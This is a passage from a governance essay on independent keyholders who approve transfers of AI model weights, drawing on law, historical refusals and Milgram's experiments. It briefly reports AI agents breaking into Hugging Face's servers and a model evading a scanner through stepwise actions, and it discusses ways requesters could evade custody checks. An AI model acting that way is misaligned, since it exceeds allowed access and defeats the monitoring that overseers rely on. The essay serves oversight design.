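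New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, but legislators removed its whistleblower section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general labour law is more useful. Its text, in Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022), protects someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they are mistaken.

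That law also covers individuals who work as independent contractors "in furtherance of an employer's business enterprise". A company could argue that an outside keyholder is there to restrain the business rather than further it. A non-profit that holds a key would not be covered, because the definition includes only natural persons. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

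The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover employees and independent contractors who report a security lapse that might let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", a description that fits problems with weight custody. A whistleblower who won could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects people who provide information or assist investigations, and has no clause on keyholders who refuse to approve a request.

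The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. If an independent trust paid the keyholders so that they stayed free of the developer's influence, the developer might not count as their employer. A volunteer would have no employer under the bill. The protections would need to cover retaliation by the company whose weights the keyholders guard, whether or not it pays them.

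Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still described both as proposals. It favours the federal standard over California's because an employee could report a serious danger without showing that it might cause a catastrophe.

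More states are adopting protections that follow California's pattern. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes comparable rules in Connecticut, in force since October 2026, and in Illinois, where whistleblower duties start in January 2027. Federal legislation could displace state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a September draft that would override state AI laws.

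The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and board members as well as employees, and counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them adequately. The directive could therefore protect an outside keyholder who reports poor security, but it does not expressly protect one who refuses to consent. It also leaves national security largely to member states, so it might not protect a keyholder when a defence contract is involved.

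### When a government orders consent

A keyholder who disobeys a court order can be fined or jailed for contempt, even if the company has promised not to sue and the agreement gives the keyholder complete discretion.

In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. The customer was Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about American surveillance. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself, but the government obtained orders for encryption keys that could have exposed the traffic of about 400,000 users. Levison supplied the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did two days later. He soon closed the service, but a secrecy order barred him from telling customers why.

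An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, largely because Levison had not raised his main legal arguments in the lower court. He had attended an early hearing without a lawyer. A keyholder should have a lawyer on call before an order arrives, partly to propose a narrower way to comply, such as supervised access instead of a full copy. American secrecy orders generally let recipients consult a lawyer but may stop them from warning the other keyholders.

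Under a k-of-n rule, a government must be able to compel k keyholders to force a release through them. If no more than two members of a 3-of-5 panel live in any one country, no single government can compel enough consents on its own territory. Spreading members across countries also obstructs courts that have a good reason to order a release. A government could still order the company to hand over weights already decrypted on the company's servers.

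The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, also gives keyholders a reason to consent. Someone who complies with an order under the act is not liable for resulting damages, while wilfully disobeying one can be a crime. Whether the government can use the act to demand model weights is unsettled, so a keyholder who thought an order went too far would have to challenge it in court while risking prosecution.

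Export controls can require a keyholder to refuse. Under American rules, a person needs a licence to pass on a decryption key if they know that doing so will release a restricted technology without the required permission. "Knowledge" can include deliberately ignoring warning signs, so a keyholder who consents without looking may still be liable. The agreement should allow even a procedural keyholder to refuse if a required export licence is missing.

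### A mistaken refusal on Friday evening

Suppose three of the five keyholders refuse the chief executive's request for the helpful-only model. They had phoned the agency, but the duty officer would not discuss the contract. On Monday an official confirms that the contract is real and that the agency needed a full copy by Saturday morning. The company owes the agency a $2 million penalty for late delivery.

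If the agreement made the keyholders procedural, they broke it by refusing consent when every item on the list was in order, and the company could sue them for the $2 million. The directed-trustee standard would not protect them, because consenting to a request they merely doubted would not have been wilful misconduct.

If the agreement let the keyholders judge the request but did not cover liability, they would have a good defence, because they made a reasonable attempt to check the purpose and the file contained no explanation of why the copy would leave without monitoring. They would probably win, but might spend a year or more paying lawyers. With the protections described above, the company could not sue unless it alleged bad faith, the independent fund would pay the keyholders' lawyers, and the customer contract would have allowed for the delay.

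Whistleblower law would give these keyholders little extra protection. SB 53 does not cover them because they are outsiders. Even an employee who refused consent would probably have no claim under California's general whistleblower law, because consenting would not have broken any law. New York's law might protect an individual contractor who reasonably believed that the copy endangered public safety.

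None of these rules should treat the mistake itself as evidence of bad faith. Even a careful keyholder's refusals will mostly be mistakes, so a company that punished each one would soon have keyholders who approved everything. The three keyholders' notes from Friday night are better evidence, especially their record of when they called the agency and what they asked the chief executive.

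## How each role fails under pressure from leadership

A good contract can protect keyholders from a lawsuit, but a company's leaders have other ways to get the weights. They can leave procedural keyholders in place and change the requirements they check. If a keyholder exercises judgment, the leaders have to persuade or pressure that person, or find someone more willing to approve the request.

### When the check still passes

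A procedural keyholder applies whatever rules are in force, so leaders can pass the check by changing the rules. If the company decides on Thursday that two signatures are enough, a request with two signatures passes on Friday. Leaders may make the change openly. Anthropic published the amendment that narrowed the range of insiders its security standard covers, and anyone checking compliance afterwards had less to check. A keyholder can object to a rule change only if the rules also say who may change them and leaders cannot rewrite that provision.

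Most rules also allow exceptions. A procedural keyholder can confirm that the right officer declared an emergency, but not that there is one.

A program can keep passing such a check for years, as one American surveillance program did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without a court order, along with other activities that stayed secret for longer. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (inspectors general of five agencies, 2009), Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days until early 2007, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed.

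In the program's early years, Attorney General John Ashcroft certified each authorisation "as to form and legality". No law required his signature. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said it reassured the NSA and the private companies that helped with the program.

The file supporting the signature looked complete. CIA analysts wrote a memo on the terrorist threat, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph that recommended the surveillance. A senior White House official had originally supplied that paragraph. No director ever declined to sign. The staff who later took over the drafting called the documents "scary memos". The threat was real, and the inspectors found the later drafting process reasonable, but an accurate account of the threat could not show whether the surveillance was lawful.

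Ashcroft's formal job was to judge whether the program was legal. For legal advice he depended on one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, whose own supervisor did not know about the program. Yoo's opinions described some of the activities inaccurately. Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the program, and wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying under a misimpression of what the NSA was doing. With a single adviser and a faulty description, he could do little more than confirm that a legal opinion existed, and he did so for over two years.

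The fault came to light after Yoo left in May 2003 and two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read his opinions.

### The Justice Department's refusal in 2004

In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that the program might not survive in its current form. Officials there replied that they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. By early March, Ashcroft and his new deputy, James Comey, shared the lawyers' concerns. The program's authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. On 4 March Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, leaving Comey in charge.

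- **6–7 March:** Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and the vice-president's counsel that some activities had to stop. The White House disagreed.
- **9 March:** Gonzales asked for a "30-day bridge". Officials met without Comey, and Vice-President Dick Cheney suggested that the president might have to proceed without the department. Later that day, by Comey's account, Cheney told him that refusing would put thousands of lives at risk.
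- **10 March:** The White House briefed congressional leaders, again without the department. Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, then took the authorisation to Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft set out his legal objections, said that he was not the attorney general at that moment, and pointed to Comey. The visitors left after five minutes.
- **11 March:** Bush signed a new authorisation, which Gonzales certified in the attorney general's place. It asserted that the president's powers overrode any law to the contrary.
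- **12 March:** Comey and Goldsmith had drafted resignation letters. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, had written one by hand at 1:30 in the morning, withdrawing the FBI from the program unless the attorney general clarified its legality. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush, who, according to Comey, seemed not to have heard the full extent of the department's objections.
- **17 March:** Bush modified some of the activities and ended others that the department considered unlawful.

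In under a week, officials had tried to persuade and hurry Comey, kept him out of two meetings, and sought the signature from Ashcroft, who was sick, before going ahead without it. Card told Mueller that he and Gonzales had not known that Comey was acting attorney general. But a memo Goldsmith had written on the subject five days before the visit listed Gonzales as a recipient. The inspectors drew much of this account from the notes and memories of the people who refused. They interviewed Gonzales, but Card and Ashcroft did not give interviews.

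Refusing to sign did not stop the program by itself, because the signature was only a custom. The threat to resign probably worked because the White House still needed things it could not get by signing in the officials' place. The FBI followed up the program's leads, and if the country's top law-enforcement officials had all resigned at once in an election year, it would have been very hard to explain why without revealing the program. Comey never ordered the FBI to stop cooperating. Goldsmith had advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch, including Comey.

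The refusal also did not permanently end the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacts whom). According to an internal NSA history quoted by the surveillance blog emptywheel in *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report* (2013), Bush gave the agency a week to stop the collection. The department and the NSA immediately began work on a court order that would let them resume it. The refusal therefore brought a judge into the decision, which is arguably all that a check on legality should do.

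The disputed activities continued for at least six days after the override. An official who shuts down a surveillance program on the seventh day still prevents most of the collection it would have done. Model weights, however, can be fully copied within hours, so keyholders who won the same argument a week later could protect only later models.

### The Treasury payment system in 2025

In early 2025 the official who resisted was defending a rubber-stamp role. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays most of the federal government's bills, nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. An officer at the agency that owes the money certifies that a payment is legal and correct. The bureau then authenticates the certificate and pays.

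David Lebryk, a career official with more than 35 years at the Treasury, was its acting secretary in the first days of Donald Trump's second term. Polantz and Mattingly's *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system* cites a source familiar with an email exchange that began on 24 January. Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming secretary, asked the Treasury to pause payments from a health program at USAID, the foreign-aid agency, "to the extent permitted by law". Katz also wanted access to the payment system for Tom Krause, who led the Treasury team of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation.

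Lebryk answered that he did not believe the Treasury could lawfully stop a payment that an agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, withdraw the payments itself. He also mentioned personal liability and copied in a Treasury lawyer. Krause replied in the middle of the night, recommending that Lebryk consider "an equal alternative liability".

Katz and Krause had a reasonable argument for holding the payments for review. The president had ordered a freeze on foreign aid, and money sent abroad is hard to get back, so waiting seemed cautious. But Lebryk objected to the payment office doing the review. If the office that pays the bills can hold back any payment its leaders dislike, nobody can rely on a certificate, and Congress loses some of its control over spending.

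Lebryk left the following week. According to the same report, the new secretary, Scott Bessent, overrode Lebryk's opposition and at first put no limits on the access of Krause's team. Within days, though, the Treasury was telling senators that the access was "read-only". Fortune (2025) reports that a federal judge then restricted it to Krause and one subordinate, Marko Elez. Gioeli told a court in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025) that Krause never had direct access and only watched over the shoulder of people who did. The Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems* reports that, in a separate case, a judge barred access on 21 February for anyone without proper vetting and clearances. The court later modified that order, and the government appealed it.

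Auditors have since found less damage than many people feared. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported preliminary findings in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) that one member of the DOGE team had access to three payment systems. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) reports that the bureau mistakenly gave a Treasury employee the power to change records in one payment database. Staff corrected the mistake the next day, and the employee had not used that power. The auditors found no evidence of fraud.

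Despite Lebryk's refusal, the aid payments soon stopped under the president's own order. This was close to the route Lebryk had proposed, because the people with authority over foreign aid made the decision. His refusal also failed to prevent the access. Senators, unions and judges secured the limits on it, though his abrupt exit after a long career helped draw their attention to an obscure office.

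A keyholder who resigns on principle also gives up the veto. The vacancy has the same effect as a refusal until somebody fills it, but if the company's leaders choose the successor, they can pick someone more willing to approve their requests. Leaders can also create the vacancy themselves, as the Air Force did when it removed Harold Hering from training.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more power than any keyholder would, because it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

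*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example of what worried them. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner, testifying at a trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit, attributed Altman's removal to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

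The decision lasted five days. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from being destroyed. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. The lawyer had warned that directors might be breaching their duties if the company fell apart. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

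Nobody amended a rule or misled the board during those five days. The directors had a valid majority and used it, but they lacked the support of employees and investors. They had said so little about their reasons that employees had to weigh a leader they knew against an accusation without details. Many employees also stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk. The episode suggests that a board may lose a formal power the first time it uses it if nobody has prepared for the reaction. It is poor evidence that pressure defeated good judgment, because the employees may have been right that the board had blundered.

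Keyholders would be in an easier position. Refusing one transfer does not threaten 700 jobs, and the company can keep serving its customers in the meantime. But if a refusal endangered a contract the company depended on, keyholders would probably face something like the employees' letter. Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so Altman and his staff could move there. A partner with its own usable copy of the weights could likewise make the keyholders' refusal irrelevant.

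### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case is relevant because the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals, and outsiders cannot settle the question. None of the three was a keyholder or had a veto over the company's weights, and the dispute was not about a request for access.

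Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR examined the incident at OpenAI's request, and Korbak was its technical contact.

OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not disclose what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning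 its safety commitments.

The researchers replied with an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and with posts of their own:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The letter maintains that he tried to follow the policies for the investigation, which OpenAI was still drawing up while the work went on.
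- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The letter explains that Wang had this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared and checked with his managers. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

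Both accounts could be partly true, because people can break a new or vague policy in good faith. A judgment-exercising keyholder could do the same. Unless the agreement says whom the keyholder may call and what they may reveal, checking a request can itself breach confidentiality, and leaders who want to remove the keyholder will have an accurate reason to give. Legal protections against retaliation are weakest when the employer can point to a real violation.

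Korbak and colleagues argue that when people are dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, the remaining staff have to guess what is still allowed. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). A keyholder bound by a secrecy clause could not have published the letter that preceded this request.

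### Milgram's experiments

Comey, Lebryk and the OpenAI directors were senior people with ready access to lawyers. Beginning in 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University on how people without those advantages respond to an authority.

Each participant believed he was helping with a memory study. He read word pairs to a "learner" in another room and pressed a switch to give an electric shock after every wrong answer. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 each time, up to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the first version Milgram published, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts.

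Milgram then varied the situation, and the results changed enormously.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about a fifth |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse first | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a related task | 37 of 40 (93%) |
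| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |

In the version with refusing peers, the participant shared the teacher's work with two accomplices. One refused to continue at 150 volts and moved to another chair, and the other refused at 210. The experimenter told the participant to carry on alone, but 36 of the 40 participants eventually stopped.

The version of Milgram's experiment in which somebody else pressed the switch is the closest to a procedural keyholder's position. A person who only confirms that a form is complete, while others order the transfer and carry it out, can easily feel that they are not responsible for the outcome. The version in which two experimenters gave contradictory orders resembles a dispute between a board and a chief executive. Almost everyone stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed, which suggests that keyholders will find it much easier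 to refuse an order if some recognised authority also opposes it.

Critics have attacked the experiments since the 1960s, first for deceiving and distressing the participants. Recordings also show the experimenter departing from the script and pressing some people well beyond four prompts. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2020 and found that those who believed it were more likely to stop. The figure of 65% may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

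Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the scientist's goals, rather than out of obedience. They note that the last prompt, the only one that was plainly an order, worked worst. If they are right, a chief executive would get further by appealing to the company's mission than by giving orders, and keyholders who admire the company would be the easiest to persuade.

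The effect of peers is also less certain than it appears from Milgram's numbers. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of 40 participants, 28 (70%) were ready to go on past that point. In another group, who had watched one other person refuse at 90 volts, 19 of 30 (63%) were, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A single refusal may not be enough, or it may have mattered that Milgram's accomplices refused later, when the learner was protesting more.

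Unlike all these volunteers, keyholders would know their role in advance, could take longer to decide, and would not have an experimenter standing over them. But they also would not hear anyone being hurt, and Milgram found that people gave stronger shocks when they could not see the victim.

The number of refusals also affects how much pressure leaders have to apply. Under a k-of-n rule, if r keyholders refuse, someone who wants the weights must change the minds of r − (n − k) of them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that means one keyholder if three refuse, and three if all five do. Suppose, for illustration, that each refuser independently has a 0.2 chance of giving way overnight.

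Three refusers: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Five refusers: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

Refusals beyond the third cut the chance of a reversal from about a half to 6%, even though they seem unnecessary when the keyholders vote. Real keyholders would influence one another, so they would more often all stand firm or all give in, which would shrink the difference.

### What leaves a trace, and what can be undone

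Some of these failures would be obvious to an outsider the same evening. Others could stay hidden for years.

| Failure | What remains on record | Who could notice before the copy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders amend the rules | A dated amendment | Anyone outside who keeps the earlier version |
| Leaders declare an exception | The declaration, but no proof of an emergency | Someone who can check the facts independently |
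| The paperwork is correct but hollow | A file that looks like any other | Only a person who asks for more than the file |
| A keyholder is persuaded or hurried | An ordinary consent, unless the keyholder noted doubts | Fellow keyholders, if they talk to one another |
| Leaders isolate a keyholder | Very little, since missed meetings leave few documents | The keyholder |
| Leaders replace a keyholder | A vacancy and an appointment | The other keyholders and whoever appoints them |
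| Leaders bypass the keyholders | Possibly only server logs that the company controls | An engineer asked to make the copy |

Procedural keyholders appear mostly in the first three rows, all of which end with a valid consent. That consent is worse than no record, because leaders can later cite it as evidence that independent people approved the transfer. The attorney general's signature served a similar purpose. Gonzales told the inspectors that, for "purely political considerations", the signature would have value if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program.

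A keyholder who exercises judgment can fail as quietly as one who rubber-stamps. If a chief executive persuades a reluctant keyholder to sign, the signature looks the same as one given without doubt. But keyholders in this role often refuse first, which makes their failures more visible. Once a keyholder has refused in writing, leaders who want to proceed have to overrule, replace or bypass someone who can describe what happened.

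In each of the historical cases, people could undo at least part of what leaders or directors had done. Bush withdrew parts of the authorisation, the Treasury corrected the mistaken access in a day, and OpenAI's board reinstated the man it had dismissed. A company can similarly restore an old rule or reappoint a keyholder, but neither step retrieves a copy of the weights. If the copy is on a known cluster and somebody independent runs the data centre, a court or a board could have the operator disconnect and wipe the machines. This is the nearest thing to a remedy, but it works only if nobody has made another copy, which becomes less likely by the hour.

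### When an overridden refusal still matters

A refusal that leaders override can still be useful if the leaders also need help from the people who refused, or from others who hear about the refusal. The White House could find a substitute for Ashcroft's signature but not for the FBI. A chief executive who has taken a copy of the weights still needs engineers to run the model, a data centre to power it and, if its use is to look lawful, a willing customer. The engineers, the data centre's operators and the customer might each stop cooperating if they learned that the keyholders had said no. They won't find out if the keyholders resign quietly or if secrecy rules forbid the keyholders to tell anyone.

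How soon an independent director hears of a refusal matters as much. Suppose three keyholders refuse the Friday request for the helpful-only model at eleven at night, and the chief executive then orders an engineer to copy it from the running servers. If the director hears within minutes, the board may be able to stop the transfer, especially if limits on outgoing data slow it down. If the director hears by Saturday afternoon, the board might still get the new cluster disconnected. If the director hears a month later, the refusal is useful mainly as evidence in court, which may deter the next chief executive but won't remove the copy.

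The refusal also affects the engineer, to whom the order to copy the model had looked like routine work on an urgent contract. An engineer who knows about the refusal cannot easily claim to have thought the transfer was authorised, and has a good reason to ask for the order in writing. With three procedural keyholders, the engineer would have received valid consent and had no reason to hesitate.

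## Arrangements that combine procedure and judgment

Nobody could investigate every request to move model weights as carefully as one from the chief executive, and most requests would not warrant it. A company can require judgment only for certain kinds of request, or only after a warning sign. It can also let keyholders delay a transfer without giving them a veto, or have reviewers assess each model long before anyone asks to move it.

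### Sorting requests

Under a sorting rule, software or procedural keyholders handle routine requests, such as a backup to an approved site. A panel of judging keyholders takes the kinds of request that could do the most harm:

- a full copy leaving the developer's secure environment
- a helpful-only version, or any other version with weakened refusals
- access for one person
- a change to the custody rules, the approved destinations, the keyholders or this list

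Sorting requests saves the panel a great deal of work. In the earlier model, a panel of five that needed four consents blocked 91% of bad requests. If all five members spent four hours on each of 1,000 requests a year, they would need 20,000 hours, or 12.5 full-time jobs. If sorting sent them only 50 of those requests, they would need 1,000 hours and would wrongly block about one legitimate request every five years, instead of four a year. But the panel never sees bad requests that get into the routine track. If one in five gets in that way, the panel blocks 73% of all bad requests.

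Each key has its own threshold for how many keyholders must consent, so a company that wants four consents for the helpful-only model and three for the ordinary one has to encrypt the two models under separate keys. Separate keys don't help when different rules apply to two requests for the same file. For example, the company may want the ordinary model to go to its own data centre after a routine check, but to a customer only after keyholders have judged the request. An outside custodian's key broker then has to verify the destination to enforce the difference.

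The requester should not choose which track a request takes. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a researcher who left Google DeepMind drafted for Google, gives that choice to the AI researchers on a proposed seven-member body that would review contracts with military, police and intelligence agencies. If any one of them thinks a contract might involve targeting weapons or profiling people in bulk, the body reviews it before the company signs. Other contracts go ahead at once, and the body looks at them within 15 business days. The researcher who drafted it expected Google's cloud division to "push deals through any loophole", and gave the division only two of the seven seats.

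Reviewing a contract after signing can still help, because the company can suspend the service, but a later review of a request for weights can only show that somebody sorted it wrongly. A safer rule would make it easier to add scrutiny than to remove it. The custodian's software would apply the list, any one keyholder could send a routine request to the panel, and only the panel could return a request to routine handling. The custodian could measure sorting mistakes with planted test requests.

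A requester can also split a sensitive request into routine ones, for example by asking for a tenth of the file at a time. OpenAI describes a long-running model that did something similar, getting round a scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A custodian could likewise add up requests by destination, recipient and model, and send the next one to the panel before the pieces make a full copy. This would fail if the requester used several recipients and the custodian did not know they were connected.

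A requester could also evade the list by relabeling a helpful-only model as a "research checkpoint", so the list should define such models by how they behave in tests. A requester might instead hide one sensitive use inside a large routine request. The Google proposal addresses this by requiring a separate finding for each agency and end user, even when one contract covers them all.

### Judgment after a trigger

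American bond trustees have narrow duties until something goes wrong. A company that sells bonds to many investors signs a contract, called an indenture, that appoints a trustee, usually a bank, to act for the investors. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 sets some of the trustee's duties, in a section that appears in the U.S. Code as *Duties and responsibility of the trustee*.

Until the borrower defaults, the trustee is responsible only for the duties that the indenture lists. Unless it acts in bad faith, it can treat the certificates it receives as true and only has to check that they meet the indenture's requirements. This is close to a procedural keyholder's role. After a default, the trustee must use its powers with the care and skill of "a prudent man" managing his own affairs. It is not liable for an honest error of judgment unless it was negligent in finding out the facts.

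A bond trustee has 90 days to tell investors about a default it knows of. If the default is not a missed payment, the trustee can withhold notice as long as it believes in good faith that doing so serves the investors. Holders of most of the debt can direct the trustee, but bonds the borrower owns do not count towards the majority. Similarly, in a keyholder arrangement, the requester and their subordinates should have no vote on whether a trigger has occurred.

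The indenture defines what counts as a default, and a narrow definition can leave the trustee with little to do. Investors in mortgage securities learned this after the 2008 financial crisis. A trust holding a pool of home loans backed each security. A servicer collected the payments and looked after foreclosed houses, while a bank acted as trustee under a contract with a similar two-stage duty. When the securities lost much of their value, investors accused the trustees of failing to act.

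In 2023 New York's highest court largely sided with the trustees in *IKB International, S.A. v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* Other firms had promised to fix or buy back defective loans, but the contracts for 25 trusts did not say who should enforce those promises. Two lower courts thought the trustees should. Judge Garcia wrote for the majority that a trustee's role before default is "essentially ministerial" and that "a right is not a duty". The contracts for another 61 trusts in the litigation expressly assigned the job of enforcement, which the majority took as evidence that the drafters knew how to assign it.

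Investors also had trouble proving that a default had occurred. U.S. Bank, a trustee, had written to servicers about problems with foreclosed houses, such as unpaid taxes, and kept a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 troubled properties. California had sued the bank over the condition of some houses. Patel (2025), in *IKB Intl., S.A. v U.S. Bank, N.A.*, held that neither the letters nor the spreadsheet established a default, because the contracts required notice or knowledge of a specific breach in a specific trust. Eight entries in the spreadsheet concerned identifiable trusts, but the servicer also had to know about the breach, and the investors had no evidence that it did. The bank had no duty to look for defaults before one occurred.

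Staying passive has not always protected trustees from legal claims. Mondaq describes a 2016 federal case in Pennsylvania suggesting that a trustee can be liable for imprudence before default. The Second Circuit's *Commerzbank AG v. U.S. Bank, N.A.* (2024) revived part of another investor's suit. But suing afterwards is an unreliable remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Commerzbank Fails to Revive Wells Fargo RMBS Suit on Appeal* (2024) reports that the same investor could not pursue claims over more than $100 million in losses, mostly because it had already sold the securities.

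In a lecture summarised by the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2020), Steven Schwarcz suggests that a trustee that learns of trouble before a default could talk to the servicer, tell the investors what it heard and ask them for directions. A procedural keyholder who notices something odd could similarly question the requester and then alert the judging panel.

A trigger for keyholders should be much easier to set off than a bond default. Borrowers bargain for narrow definitions of default because a default can make the whole debt due at once, whereas a false alarm about weights means some hours of reading for the panel. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes the related recommendation that staff at a possible government-run AI project should have to report dangerous capabilities well before the point at which work must stop.

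Suitable triggers might include a recent change to the custody rules, the replacement of a keyholder, a staff objection or a dispute over who runs the company. Any of these could send every request to the panel for the next 30 days. One person's report should be enough to activate a trigger, without proof that anyone else knew. Unlike a missed bond payment, which is hard to hide, a plan to misuse weights may give no warning before the request arrives, so a company that relied on triggers alone could lose its weights before anyone had exercised judgment.

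### Power to delay and give notice

The review body in the Google proposal could delay a contract but not block it. It would have ten business days to review the contract after receiving complete documents, and could take ten more by issuing a written hold. If it said nothing by then, the contract could proceed. If it found that the contract broke the standards, the company could not go ahead until the chief scientist or chief executive either began fixing the problem or explained in writing why they were proceeding anyway.

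*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* relies on publicity inside the company to discourage overrides. AI staff would receive a yearly report on how often leaders had overruled the body. If six of the seven members still objected, or five in a case about the use of force, they would send the dispute to a board committee, which would not have to act. Leaders could dissolve the body only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice, which would have to disclose the body's unresolved findings.

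Employees assigned to a deployment could also ask whether leaders had overridden a finding about it. If they had, the company could not require those employees to keep working on it. This may be the proposal's strongest pressure on leaders, because the company needs employees to carry out its contracts. The pressure would be weaker for a finished copy of the weights, which a few engineers could run.

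The employees would not learn why the body had objected, because a company lawyer would attend its deliberations to make them legally privileged, and only the general counsel could waive that privilege. The route to the board might also not survive negotiations, since the researcher included it partly as something to give up. Staffing the body would take the equivalent of at least 5.4 full-time jobs, with seven members each spending a fifth of their time on it and the required four full-time staff.

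The body would have a real veto over one matter, the removal of the monitoring that detects violations. A company that did not want to give keyholders a general veto could divide powers the same way, letting them delay most sensitive transfers but refuse any copy of the weights that would run without monitoring.

Keyholders who can only delay need someone else to act during the delay, and that person must learn of the hold quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a channel the US government set up in 1959 for urgent national security warnings. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A custodian could similarly alert an independent director automatically, and a regulator if the law provided for one. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that a dissent channel resolve disputes as well as record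 them, and that a representative keep the objector anonymous.

A three-day delay would give a board time to stop a chief executive who had just lost its confidence and was trying to take a copy of the weights. It would do little against one who had planned for months and filed the request three days early. It would also fail if the director supported the chief executive or did not read the messages in time.

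### Reviewing a model at each stage

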